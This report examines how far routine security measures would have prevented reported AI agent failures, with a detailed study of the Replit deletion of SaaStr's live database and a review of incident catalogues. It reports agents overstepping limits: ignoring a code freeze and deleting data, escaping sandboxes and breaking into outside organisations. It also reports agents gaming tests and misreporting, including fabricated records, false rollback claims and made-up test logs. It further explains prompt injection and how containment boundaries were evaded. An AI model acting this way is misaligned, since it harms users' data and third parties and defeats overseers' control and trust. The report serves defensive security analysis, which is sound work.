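# How many reported AI agent failures would ordinary security hygiene have prevented?

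## The question and the four safeguards

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Companies sell agents that write and run software, answer mail, fill in web forms and move money. Some of these agents have deleted databases, leaked private data, sent money to the wrong person or entered the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the task. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found 199 such events that were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and met its criteria for study.

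This report asks how many reported AI agent failures would have been prevented by four routine security measures: restricting access (least privilege), replacing passwords and keys (credential rotation), restricting outbound network traffic (egress filtering) and keeping records that someone watches (logging). Security teams used such measures to contain faulty programs and stolen passwords long before agents existed, and these four often come up in discussions of agent failures. The answer affects where effort should go, because an administrator can fix a missing access restriction in an afternoon, while a failure that gets past every restriction requires changes to the agent or the model inside it.

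### How an agent gets its reach

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with code, often called scaffolding, which sends it a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffolding executes the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, count browsers, coding environments and bank accounts among the tools. Many agents also load third-party tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

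Most useful tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows a system whose request it is handling. Owners often give agents these credentials without making a deliberate decision. A browser agent can use any sign-ins its user has saved. A coding agent runs in a workspace where developers keep database passwords in settings that any program there can read. On Replit, a service for building software in a browser, one such setting holds both the address and the password of the application's database, according to its documentation. What an agent can access therefore depends on the account it runs under and the secrets in its workspace, and only loosely on the task its owner gave it. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent whose user had given it remote command-line access to a computer. It made changes nobody had asked for and left the computer unusable.

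### What counts as an agent incident

An agent incident is an event in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Ezell and colleagues include any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, and the OECD definition they quote covers all AI systems. The narrower definition excludes cases where a person acts on a chatbot's bad advice, or where a thief steals data from an AI company without an agent being involved. Limiting an agent's access would not have helped in either case.

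Only some incidents involve an attacker. The usual method of attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes that event as a demonstrated attack because nobody documented harm to a customer, and keeps it separate from realised harm, meaning damage to a real party. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but a demonstration shows only that the damage was possible.

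Deliberate misuse by the agent's owner falls outside the definition. A criminal who runs an agent to break into a company chooses the agent's permissions, holds its keys and reads its logs. Least privilege would not have restrained that agent, because the person who sets its limits wants none. The victim's own defences matter a great deal in such a case, but they concern intrusion in general. Wang and colleagues also exclude incidents with a malicious owner.

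### What each safeguard does

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. The limit is enforced by the system that receives the agent's request, such as a database, cloud provider or operating system, rather than by the agent itself. Before acting, that system checks the request against the permissions attached to the agent's credential, which someone has set in advance. It refuses a request outside those permissions whether the cause is a careless mistake, an injected instruction or a bad plan. The weakness is that it also allows any permitted request, whatever the reason behind it. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments, for example, so the check passes even when the recipient is wrong.

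Credential rotation protects against a leaked key if the old key stops working before a thief uses it. Owners either set keys to expire on a schedule or replace them when they suspect a leak. Replit's documentation, for example, tells customers to regenerate their live database's credentials if the connection details get out. A thief who uses a key ten minutes after taking it will usually still succeed, unless the key was very short-lived. Rotation also doesn't limit what the legitimate agent can do, because the agent receives the new key with the same permissions.

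With egress filtering, an operator limits the outside addresses that a system can send data to or fetch from. The filter sits at the edge of the network and can stop an agent from posting a customer list to an attacker's server or downloading a malicious program from an unknown site. An ordinary filter allows or blocks traffic by its destination, so it doesn't stop a secret from leaving through an approved address, such as a popular code-hosting site. It also doesn't prevent damage that stays inside the network.

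Logging means recording what an agent did, with alerts that someone is expected to act on. Because the alerts come after the action, logging can prevent harm only when the harm takes time and someone responds before it is complete. A deletion that finishes in two seconds is too fast for that. Logs also help people find out what happened. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs for investigators, and they point out that incident databases, which depend mostly on public information, usually lack material such as the agent's written reasoning.

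People who build AI tests often combine several of these limits in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox depends on each of those limits, so when an agent gets out, it is useful to know which permission or network rule was missing.

People readily credit the four safeguards with the effects of two other ordinary measures, backups and human approval. Backups restore data after a loss but do not prevent it. Human approval comes before the event, as when a company requires a second person to sign off on a change to a live system, which many do. Unlike a permission check, approval depends on that person's attention. Some vendors now build approval prompts for single agent actions, but this is engineering made for agents more than traditional hygiene. If a backup rescued the data or a person refused the action,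 none of the four safeguards should get credit for that outcome.

### When a safeguard "would have prevented" a failure

Hindsight makes every incident look preventable, because once an agent has deleted a table, anyone can write a rule that forbids deleting that table. A fair test therefore counts a safeguard only if it meets three conditions: it was common practice at the time, the operator would have set it up in the normal way without unusual strictness, and the operator would have chosen it without knowing what was about to go wrong. A restriction so tight that the agent could no longer do its job fails the second condition, since no one would have left it switched on.

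The results are judgments about mechanisms, not measurements. Kumar and colleagues say their registry cannot support estimates of how well controls work, because public reports supply no comparison systems that ran with the control in place. They also leave control outcomes out of their statistics because the sources lack adequate information. A careful reader of incident reports can often tell whether a given request would have been refused, but cannot work out from them how often a safeguard succeeds across all the agents in use.

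Each safeguard in each case receives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prevented | The harmful step would have failed |
| Reduced | The harmful step would have succeeded, but with less damage, fewer systems affected or a shorter duration |
| Detected only | The full harm would have occurred, and someone would have learned of it sooner or with better evidence |
| Not prevented | The safeguard would have made no difference to the harm |
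| Undetermined | The public facts do not settle the matter |

A failure may be judged "prevented" whether the safeguard was absent or present. If it was absent, the judgment concerns what a normal version would have done. If it was present and failed, the judgment depends on why. If someone had misconfigured it, a normal configuration might still have worked, and the case remains a lapse in hygiene. If it worked as designed and the harm happened anyway, the case is direct evidence that the safeguard was not enough, which is stronger than any reasoning about a safeguard nobody had installed.

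### Replit and the SaaStr database

The deletion of a company's live database in July 2025 is among the best-known agent incidents, and it involved no attacker. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. He had spent about nine days building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the production (live) database. It contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July.

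Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. Standing instructions in a file also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission, as the German technology site heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports from Lemkin's screenshots. In the same screenshots, the agent explains that a query had made the database appear empty and that it had then run a command that pushes a new structure to the database. This explanation is text that a model generated after the event, not a log, and it doesn't establish whether the data was already gone when the query came back empty.

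On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never have been possible. NDTV's article describes the loss of a whole code base, but Masad and SaaStr both wrote that the deletion affected the database.

The accounts differ more seriously on how bad the loss was. The AI Incident Database reports "significant data loss", and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, calls the loss permanent. But Lemkin posted on 19 July that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked after all, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The live data was missing for about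 a day, which is realised harm, but much less than the two databases suggest.

Part of the delay came from the agent's output, which stated that rollback was impossible and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. SaaStr attributes the false statement to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. In an interview with Nolan (2025) for *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, Lemkin later said that he should have challenged the statement.

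#### Verdicts

Least privilege would have prevented the deletion. Here it would normally mean a separate development database with its own password, and an agent that holds only that password. Software teams had worked this way for years before 2025, and doing so didn't require predicting what an agent might do. According to Replit's later announcement, reproduced by PulseAugur, its applications had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. Lemkin had not realised this. With separate credentials, the same command would have damaged a test database instead.

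The verdict is based only on Masad's statement that an agent doing development work could alter live data, not on the agent's account of the command, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues later reran the case with and without the shared database, and their results support the same explanation.

There were no separate credentials. There was a code freeze, but it was only a request from Lemkin in the agent's input, and the model did not comply. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce the freeze. If Replit had been able to withdraw the agent's write permission during the freeze, that would also have been least privilege, because an agent does not need to write to a frozen project.

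Replit began rolling out the separation within days. Its current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. However, applications that users had copied from older ones went on sharing the original's database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database also still carry over to the live one when a user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection at that point depends on the user rather than on the agent's permissions.

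Credential rotation would not have prevented the deletion, because nobody had stolen a key. Replit supplied the agent's workspace with the current password, and a password issued that morning would still have let the agent delete the same records.

Egress filtering would not have helped either. The database was at an outside address, since another company, Neon, hosted it for Replit, but the application needed that connection to run, so any normal filter would have allowed it. A network rule to keep development work away from live data would have required separate databases, and there was only one. With two, such a rule would amount to the separation already credited to least privilege.

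Logging would have detected the deletion but not prevented it, because the command ran in one step and nobody could have responded to an alert in time. Lemkin noticed the loss without help, so an alert would have sped up detection only modestly. A proper log would have been more useful afterwards, because it could have shown which command removed the data and the order of events. The public still knows these details mainly from the agent's own output.

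The four safeguards would not have prevented some of what went wrong in those days. The agent also filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, as The Register reports, and it gave a false answer about rollback when an accurate one mattered most. Separate credentials limit the damage an agent can do when it disregards an instruction, but they don't stop it from giving false reports.

#### What the backup changed

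The data was recovered because earlier states of it still existed. Neon explains that on Replit, the service can open the database as it stood at a saved checkpoint, within a set window, without first making a full copy. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback affects the entire development environment. The live data was in the same database as the test data, which exposed it to the agent but probably also allowed a development rollback to restore it.

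Recovery reversed a loss that would otherwise have been permanent, but it changes none of the four verdicts, which concern the deletion itself. A rollback also discards every change made after the checkpoint, so a business that had been taking orders in the meantime would lose those orders. For production databases, Replit's *Data recovery* now lists seven days of history on the company's Core plan, so a rollback can't restore data if nobody notices the deletion until the eighth day.

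## Three views of why agents fail

The Replit deletion had two causes. The agent had a password to the live database, and it ran a destructive command during a code freeze. Removing either cause would have saved the records. Writers on agent security disagree about which kind of cause deserves the effort. Many security practitioners blame the access and treat an agent as one more user with too many permissions (the access view). Some researchers argue that agents often misuse access they need, so operators need safeguards built for agents (the engineering view). Several AI developers and evaluators also blame the model's conduct, because a capable agent looks for gaps in the controls around it (the conduct view).

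### The access view

This argument starts from the premise that an agent can cause harm only by sending requests to other systems, which act on them only when their settings allow it. Its supporters add that in the reported cases someone had left those settings too loose, and that a permission check works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request. If so, companies already have most of the controls they need but have not applied them to agents.

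Bonner (2026), in *AI Agents in Production*, calls two corporate incidents preventable and describes the missing controls as "largely extensions of existing security practices". In the first, which the Financial Times reported, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage while working with an engineer's permissions but without the peer approval an engineer would normally need. In the second, at Meta in March 2026, an internal agent gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours after someone acted on it. The argument fits the Kiro case well but the Meta case poorly, because a person took the harmful step at Meta and limits on the agent's own permissions would not have prevented it.

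In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar makes the broader claim that an AI attacker's techniques don't differ from a human's, and that "The controls that stop one stop the other." McKerchar was responding to Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its test agents had broken into three organisations' systems. The agents exploited weak passwords, reused credentials and pages that required no login. However, two different parties were responsible for the controls. The testers should have confined the agents to their own network, and the victims should have had passwords that blocked them.

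In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, database specialist Steve Jones (writing as way0utwest, 2026) likewise compares such agents to bored human hackers who find or guess credentials. But Jones doubts that many organisations will apply the controls well, since developers and administrators regularly misconfigure SQL Server, a database system that Jones considers simple. If Jones is right, even a commonly used safeguard can fail often.

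HiddenLayer, which published Bonner's article, sells security for AI systems, and Sophos sells security more widely, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. Readers can check the mechanism without trusting either company, but Bonner recommends more than ordinary hygiene, including software that stops unsafe actions as they happen and detection of planted instructions. Bonner concedes that prompt injection can redirect an agent without changing its permissions, and that access governance doesn't address this.

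### The engineering view

Some researchers consider ordinary hygiene too coarse, mainly because of prompt injection. A useful agent needs real access, and its model can't reliably separate its owner's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. An agent can therefore do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. To prevent that, a safeguard has to account for the current task, the source of an instruction and the destination of the data.

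Researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities make this case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. They argue that separate software, called a reference monitor, should check each action against an explicit policy before the action takes effect. The researchers endorse least privilege, but they say that how to write suitable policies for agents is still an open research problem.

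They explain the difficulty by comparing agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions it needs, which the user approves at installation. An agent's owner gives it a new task in ordinary language each time, often leaving out details that the agent must find along the way, so the right permissions change with the task. Somebody also has to turn an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into a rule that software can enforce, although what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. Existing tools typically leave that translation to another language model, with no guarantee that the rule is correct.

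The researchers also examined eleven attacks on real products. They marked six as violating the security principle of least privilege and all eleven as violating secure information flow, meaning that information went somewhere it should not have gone. This suggests that narrower permissions would have left much of the problem in place. But the sample is lopsided, because every case involves an outside attacker and ten of the eleven come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger.

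The proposed remedy, information flow control, is also unfinished. Software labels each piece of data with its source and tracks the label as the data moves. When a model combines data from several sources, the software can currently only give the output all of their labels. Soon all the data has every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide which data may leave the system.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test that an owner can apply today. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to coin the term prompt injection, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

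- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Each capability is a normal part of a useful agent. An agent that reads email already has the first two, since strangers can send messages to the inbox. The danger comes from combining them, so an administrator who reviews permissions one at a time can miss it.

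Willison distrusts products that detect malicious instructions. Their vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that the only solution is to remove one of the three capabilities, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. That advice is close to egress filtering, an ordinary safeguard, although Willison's argument for it rests on the peculiarities of language models. However, it applies only to data theft, and not to cases like Replit, where nobody planted instructions and the damage didn't depend on any data leaving.

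The line between ordinary and agent-specific safeguards is not always clear. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, discusses an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on, and it acted on someone else's. CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition. A traditional security engineer could reply that booking systems have always needed to check whose reservation a customer is changing.

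### The conduct view

People who hold the conduct view agree that barriers are needed but doubt that they will be enough. They argue that a capable agent often tries other routes when it can't complete a task by the intended one. In their view, every barrier has a gap its builders missed, and better models are better at finding it. An operator who works only on barriers therefore has to keep ahead of agents that improve with each release.

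Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that more capable models make fewer mistakes but also reach their goals in ways its staff did not foresee, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

OpenAI reached a similar position after its test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now "work around technical controls". It attributes the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Training had rewarded some of that behaviour, which made it more likely to recur.

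Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the same agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This finding is central to the conduct view, because stating the task's limits more clearly would probably not have stopped an agent that already recognised them. Ajeya Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She said that in six months the agents will be much more capable and, with the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes.

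Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluator Apollo Research, notes in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. This suggests to him that the behaviour is hard to eliminate rather than a quirk of one company's training. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to calling such agents rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." People chose the task and built the flawed environment. Her objection has force, because much of the evidence for the conduct view comes from hacking tests in which developers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why agents attacked organisations nobody had asked them to attack.

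### Where the views agree

The three diagnoses are compatible. Most people who hold them recommend several layers of defence and differ mainly in which layer they trust. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment. In it, OpenAI describes fundamentals such as least privilege as vital as ever, but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Anthropic believes its own test incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but adds that its model Claude should still behave appropriately when other layers fail.

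McKerchar, in turn, values a model's built-in guardrails as an extra defence, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the rest of the system. Its policies are meant to block a prohibited action whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own objective led to it.

An exercise at Anthropic shows why even a developer that works on its agents' conduct needs barriers. In February 2026 a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that looked routine but included a request to send stored credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the agent's legitimate user, a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would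 stop such an attack.

### Five points of dispute

#### Which incidents count

Each group tends to cite cases that fit its diagnosis. Bonner chose two company incidents with missing approvals or permissions, and the engineering researchers chose attacks by outsiders. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, so an agent that deleted the wrong table by mistake would not qualify. Of the 44, 25 had elements of both overreach and deception. The list shows that such conduct occurs, but not what share of all failures it accounts for. Simulations are even weaker evidence of that share. Anthropic researchers report that agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts in experiments, and they state that these are not real-world incidents.

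A fairer sample would include every incident that did actual harm, whatever its cause. If most of them involved permissions the task didn't need, that would support the access view. If agents mostly misused permissions they did need, that would support the engineering view. The strongest support for the conduct view would be cases in ordinary use where an agent got past a restriction that was working as designed.

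#### Whether access can be narrow while the agent stays useful

Bonner points out that least privilege is already standard for service accounts, the accounts that programs run under. The engineering researchers would reply that those programs have fixed tasks. Experience so far supports both sides. Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent write only to the project folder and blocks network access by default. The agent runs inside it largely without interruption, with 84% fewer permission prompts. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's outbound requests, but its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in a post reproduced by Willison that the mode is "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality.

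When operators can't limit an agent's access in advance, they often ask a person to approve individual actions, and people do this badly. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, though most of those requests may have been harmless. In a later controlled test that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid participants each received one clearly dangerous command among the prompts, and only 13.6% refused it.

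An informative trial would give agents a normal range of work with permissions fixed beforehand. If they finished nearly all of it, the access view would look right. The engineering view would look stronger if completion fell sharply, or if staff kept widening the permissions to get work done.

#### Whether safeguards hold against an agent that searches for gaps

Cotra's "losing battle" is a prediction that they won't. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports one tester's finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer often used as a sandbox, can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), worries about the services that agents share. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left one another instructions in a shared software store, and personal agents could do the same through email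 or shared documents.

The engineering researchers think the OpenAI case shows that the checks were incomplete, not that containment is impossible. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the shared store could reach the internet on an agent's behalf, so the checks never covered the whole boundary. Anthropic's experience partly supports this view. The widely used isolation software it relied on proved dependable, but a traffic filter written by its own engineers let data out.

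Testers could check Cotra's prediction by setting each new model against the same well-configured enclosure and repairing known flaws between rounds. Escapes that mostly relied on neglected settings would favour the access view. If escapes became rare and stayed rare as models improved, the engineering researchers would have good evidence that sound design can keep up. If new escapes kept appearing, that would support Cotra's prediction.

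#### Whether detection counts as prevention

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the test incidents of summer 2026 had different causes, but that in every case nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But on 27 June a simpler tool had already led responders to earlier activity by agents in the same test, and the staff on call decided to let the run continue.

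OpenAI's monitor reads the model's written reasoning, so its success would be evidence for alignment methods more than for ordinary logging. Ordinary logs are particularly weak against prompt injection because, as Anthropic notes, once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Detailed incident timelines would help settle this dispute. If ordinary alerts regularly came hours before the harm, practitioners such as Martin could fairly count logging as prevention. If only a record of the model's reasoning gave useful warning, that would support the conduct view. If the logs looked normal until the data was gone, that would support the case for agent-specific engineering.

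#### How far anyone can rely on conduct

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a post that calls controls built around predicting a model's behaviour "the wrong approach entirely", because nobody can list everything a model might try. The engineering researchers add that an operator who tightens a written policy can be sure that it still forbids everything it did before, whereas retraining a model doesn't provide that assurance.

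Anthropic agrees that defences inside the model will never be fully effective, but it has evidence of improvement. On one benchmark of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. In a later evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 attacks on three newer models failed. Even if those attacks were independent of one another, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Real attackers also choose their own methods. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the defence would recognise a malicious download among ordinary-looking set-up instructions.

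Agents' conduct when no attacker is involved has improved less. When Anthropic recreated the most serious of its test incidents in simulation, the original model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual scaffolding and standing instructions. Instructions don't remove permissions, so to the extent that they caused the drop, the models' conduct made a large difference to the outcome.

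The best evidence would come from comparisons that hold access constant and change only the model's training or instructions. Large improvements in behaviour would favour the conduct view if they held up against independent attackers and in tests the model could not distinguish from real use. If determined attackers still succeeded regularly, operators would have to treat the model as untrusted, as the engineering researchers propose. METR is also asking for independent investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outside experts would run the models involved and analyse their training data, which could show whether training had rewarded the behaviour.

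## What the incident catalogues count

Comparing the three views fairly would require a complete list of harmful incidents. Nobody has one, but several groups have collected the incidents that became public. The most useful collection for this comparison is the catalogue Wang and colleagues published in November 2026 as part of ROGUE-AI, their project to rerun reported incidents.

### How Wang and colleagues built their catalogue

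AI agents did most of the cataloguing. Some ran six rounds of web searches, and another applied written rules about what to include, which yielded 253 incidents. A checking agent then looked for the most detailed source behind each report, such as a company's own post-mortem or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 records unchanged and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven stayed unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two involved a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

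The researchers kept the 199 of 244 verified incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. They also excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and incidents that nobody could rerun without training a model. Only 29 of the 199 rest on news reports alone.

Two language models from different companies then read a summary of each incident and picked its main cause from a written guide. A third model settled disagreements. The guide's rule for reports with several causes was to pick the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database therefore counts as hitting a wrong target, even if the agent's instructions were unclear.

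One of the researchers read 30 incidents drawn at random and agreed with the stated cause in all of them. In a stricter test, the model that had settled the disagreements relabelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the main cause in 55. The catalogue is therefore fairly reliable on whether anyone attacked the agent, but less reliable on why the agent failed.

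### Harm in practice and attacks in demonstrations

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm and 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already in use. Another 28 come from developers' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The failures researchers demonstrate are very different from those that usually cause harm. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused actual harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 incidents.

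| Main cause | What the agent did | Incidents with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient, amount or similar | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 |
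| Prompt injection | Followed planted text as an instruction | 2 |
| Other causes | Used a malicious add-on, for example | 9 |

These figures appear to support the access view, because most of the harm came from agents that made ordinary mistakes while they had enough access to make those mistakes damaging. The strongest evidence for the conduct view is the goal overreach and instruction disregard cases, which together account for 17 of the 72. But the whole catalogue contains only six overreach incidents from outside developers' own test environments, so at least four of the ten overreach cases counted here began in those environments. The test-environment cases did real harm, but they are weaker evidence about agents in everyday use.

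Two cases of prompt injection give the engineering view little support, but the true number may be higher. A company notices within hours that its database is gone, but it may never find out that its agent sent a file to a stranger. Researchers also have good reason to publish new attacks, while criminals keep theirs secret. The 76 demonstrations show that many products were vulnerable, but neither figure measures how often anyone exploited them.

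### What other collections add

Kumar and colleagues built their Agent Incident Registry with more human labour and a wider scope. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Every record needed a source they could open and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second checked them all but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

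The registry contains 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused actual harm. These failures don't necessarily confirm the 62 cases in ROGUE-AI, because the registry also covers self-driving vehicles and other machines that contain no language model. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself acted and somebody suffered harm, 34 of 81 (42%) had no adversary, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI.

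Scope probably explains much of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents with malicious owners and counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately, whereas the registry includes misuse and puts observed attacks of all kinds in one class. The catalogues also cover different periods, and in ROGUE-AI the incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Both catalogues include many cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but such cases are a large majority in only one of them.

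*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on user reports rather than news stories. It covers 16,586 fault reports filed on the code-hosting site GitHub about 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports concerned safety, and three people read the 789 that remained. They confirmed 547 failures in ordinary work and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. Over 65% of the cases involved bug fixing or system set-up.

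A report in this study can have several labels, so the categories overlap. In 134 cases the agent destroyed data or code without authorisation, and in 100 it got around an access control or other boundary. How strongly those 100 cases support the conduct view depends on what enforced the boundary. In one example, an agent was supposed to work in a single directory but used a relative file path to reach another project and edit its source files. If the operating system had denied the agent's account access to that project, the agent could not have edited those files this way. Many coding tools state such limits in a settings file or a prompt. When an agent ignores a limit of that kind, it does not show that least privilege failed, because nobody had applied it.

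The study also includes failures that no access control could prevent. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 cases in which an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and 53 in which it produced false evidence, such as a made-up test log. These cases are users' own accounts, which companies have rarely confirmed, and they come only from people who chose to file a report.

A vendor's count suggests the same conclusion but is harder to use. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the data-security company Cyera, started with 7,246 public records. Halamish and Tokarev sorted them with a series of prompts to Anthropic's Claude and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases. They attribute 188 of these to AI systems that did direct harm without an outside attacker. Deletion was the most common harm, with 65 cases.

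Their three category totals add up to 218 rather than 188, and they don't explain the difference. Their examples also include stalled robotaxis and customer records that a retailer's chatbot service left in an exposed database, neither of which is an agent incident in the sense used here. The 188 cases can't be added to the other counts because all these collections draw on overlapping sources, and several include the Replit deletion.

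### A tempting sum

Wang and colleagues advise companies to use least privilege because it limits the cost of mistakes that involve a wrong target or unchecked authority. Those two causes account for 23 and 21 of the 72 incidents with realised harm. Adding them gives 44 of 72, or 61%, which looks like an answer to the question of how many failures ordinary security would have prevented. (METR's list of 44 incidents is a different set.)

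The figure could easily be too high. Security hygiene can limit the damage from a mistake without preventing it, so many of the 44 might rate only "reduced" on the scale used for the Replit case, and some would rate "not prevented". An agent with permission to make payments can still get the target wrong by sending the wrong amount or paying the wrong recipient. An agent that tidies a folder can still delete the wrong files in it, even if it has no access to anything else.

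Unchecked authority matches the four safeguards even less closely. Under the labelling guide, it applies only when no other cause does and the agent did roughly what it was asked, but took a step that a human process would have held up. The missing control may have been a narrower permission or a second person's approval. Wang and colleagues recommend approval for destructive commands and payments, as well as separate credentials, but approval is not one of the four safeguards.

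The figure could also be too low, because the sum counts none of the other 28 incidents as preventable by least privilege. An agent that goes beyond its task can do little there if its credentials cover only that task. The guide's example of instruction disregard is a broken code freeze, which is what happened at Replit, and separate credentials would have prevented that deletion. The sum also leaves out the other three safeguards. Ten of the 72 incidents disclosed data, and an egress filter might have stopped some of those.

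Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. When the model labelled the 72 incidents again, it gave 17 of them a different main cause. The two categories would contain 27 incidents (38%) if all 17 changes had moved incidents out of them, and 61 (85%) if all 17 had moved incidents in, though neither extreme is likely.

These labels describe the agent's mistake, but the question is about the access the agent had when it made the mistake. The task may or may not have needed access to the wrong target, and only the details of each case show which. The 61% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of failures that security hygiene would have prevented, but it is a reason to examine deletions and payments one at a time.

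### What public reports leave out

Those details are often missing. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for each agent's tool access, but it is marked unknown in all 487 records. In 390 records, or 80%, the sources don't establish what happened to any security control. A report may leave out a control that existed because the journalist didn't ask about it or the company preferred not to disclose it.

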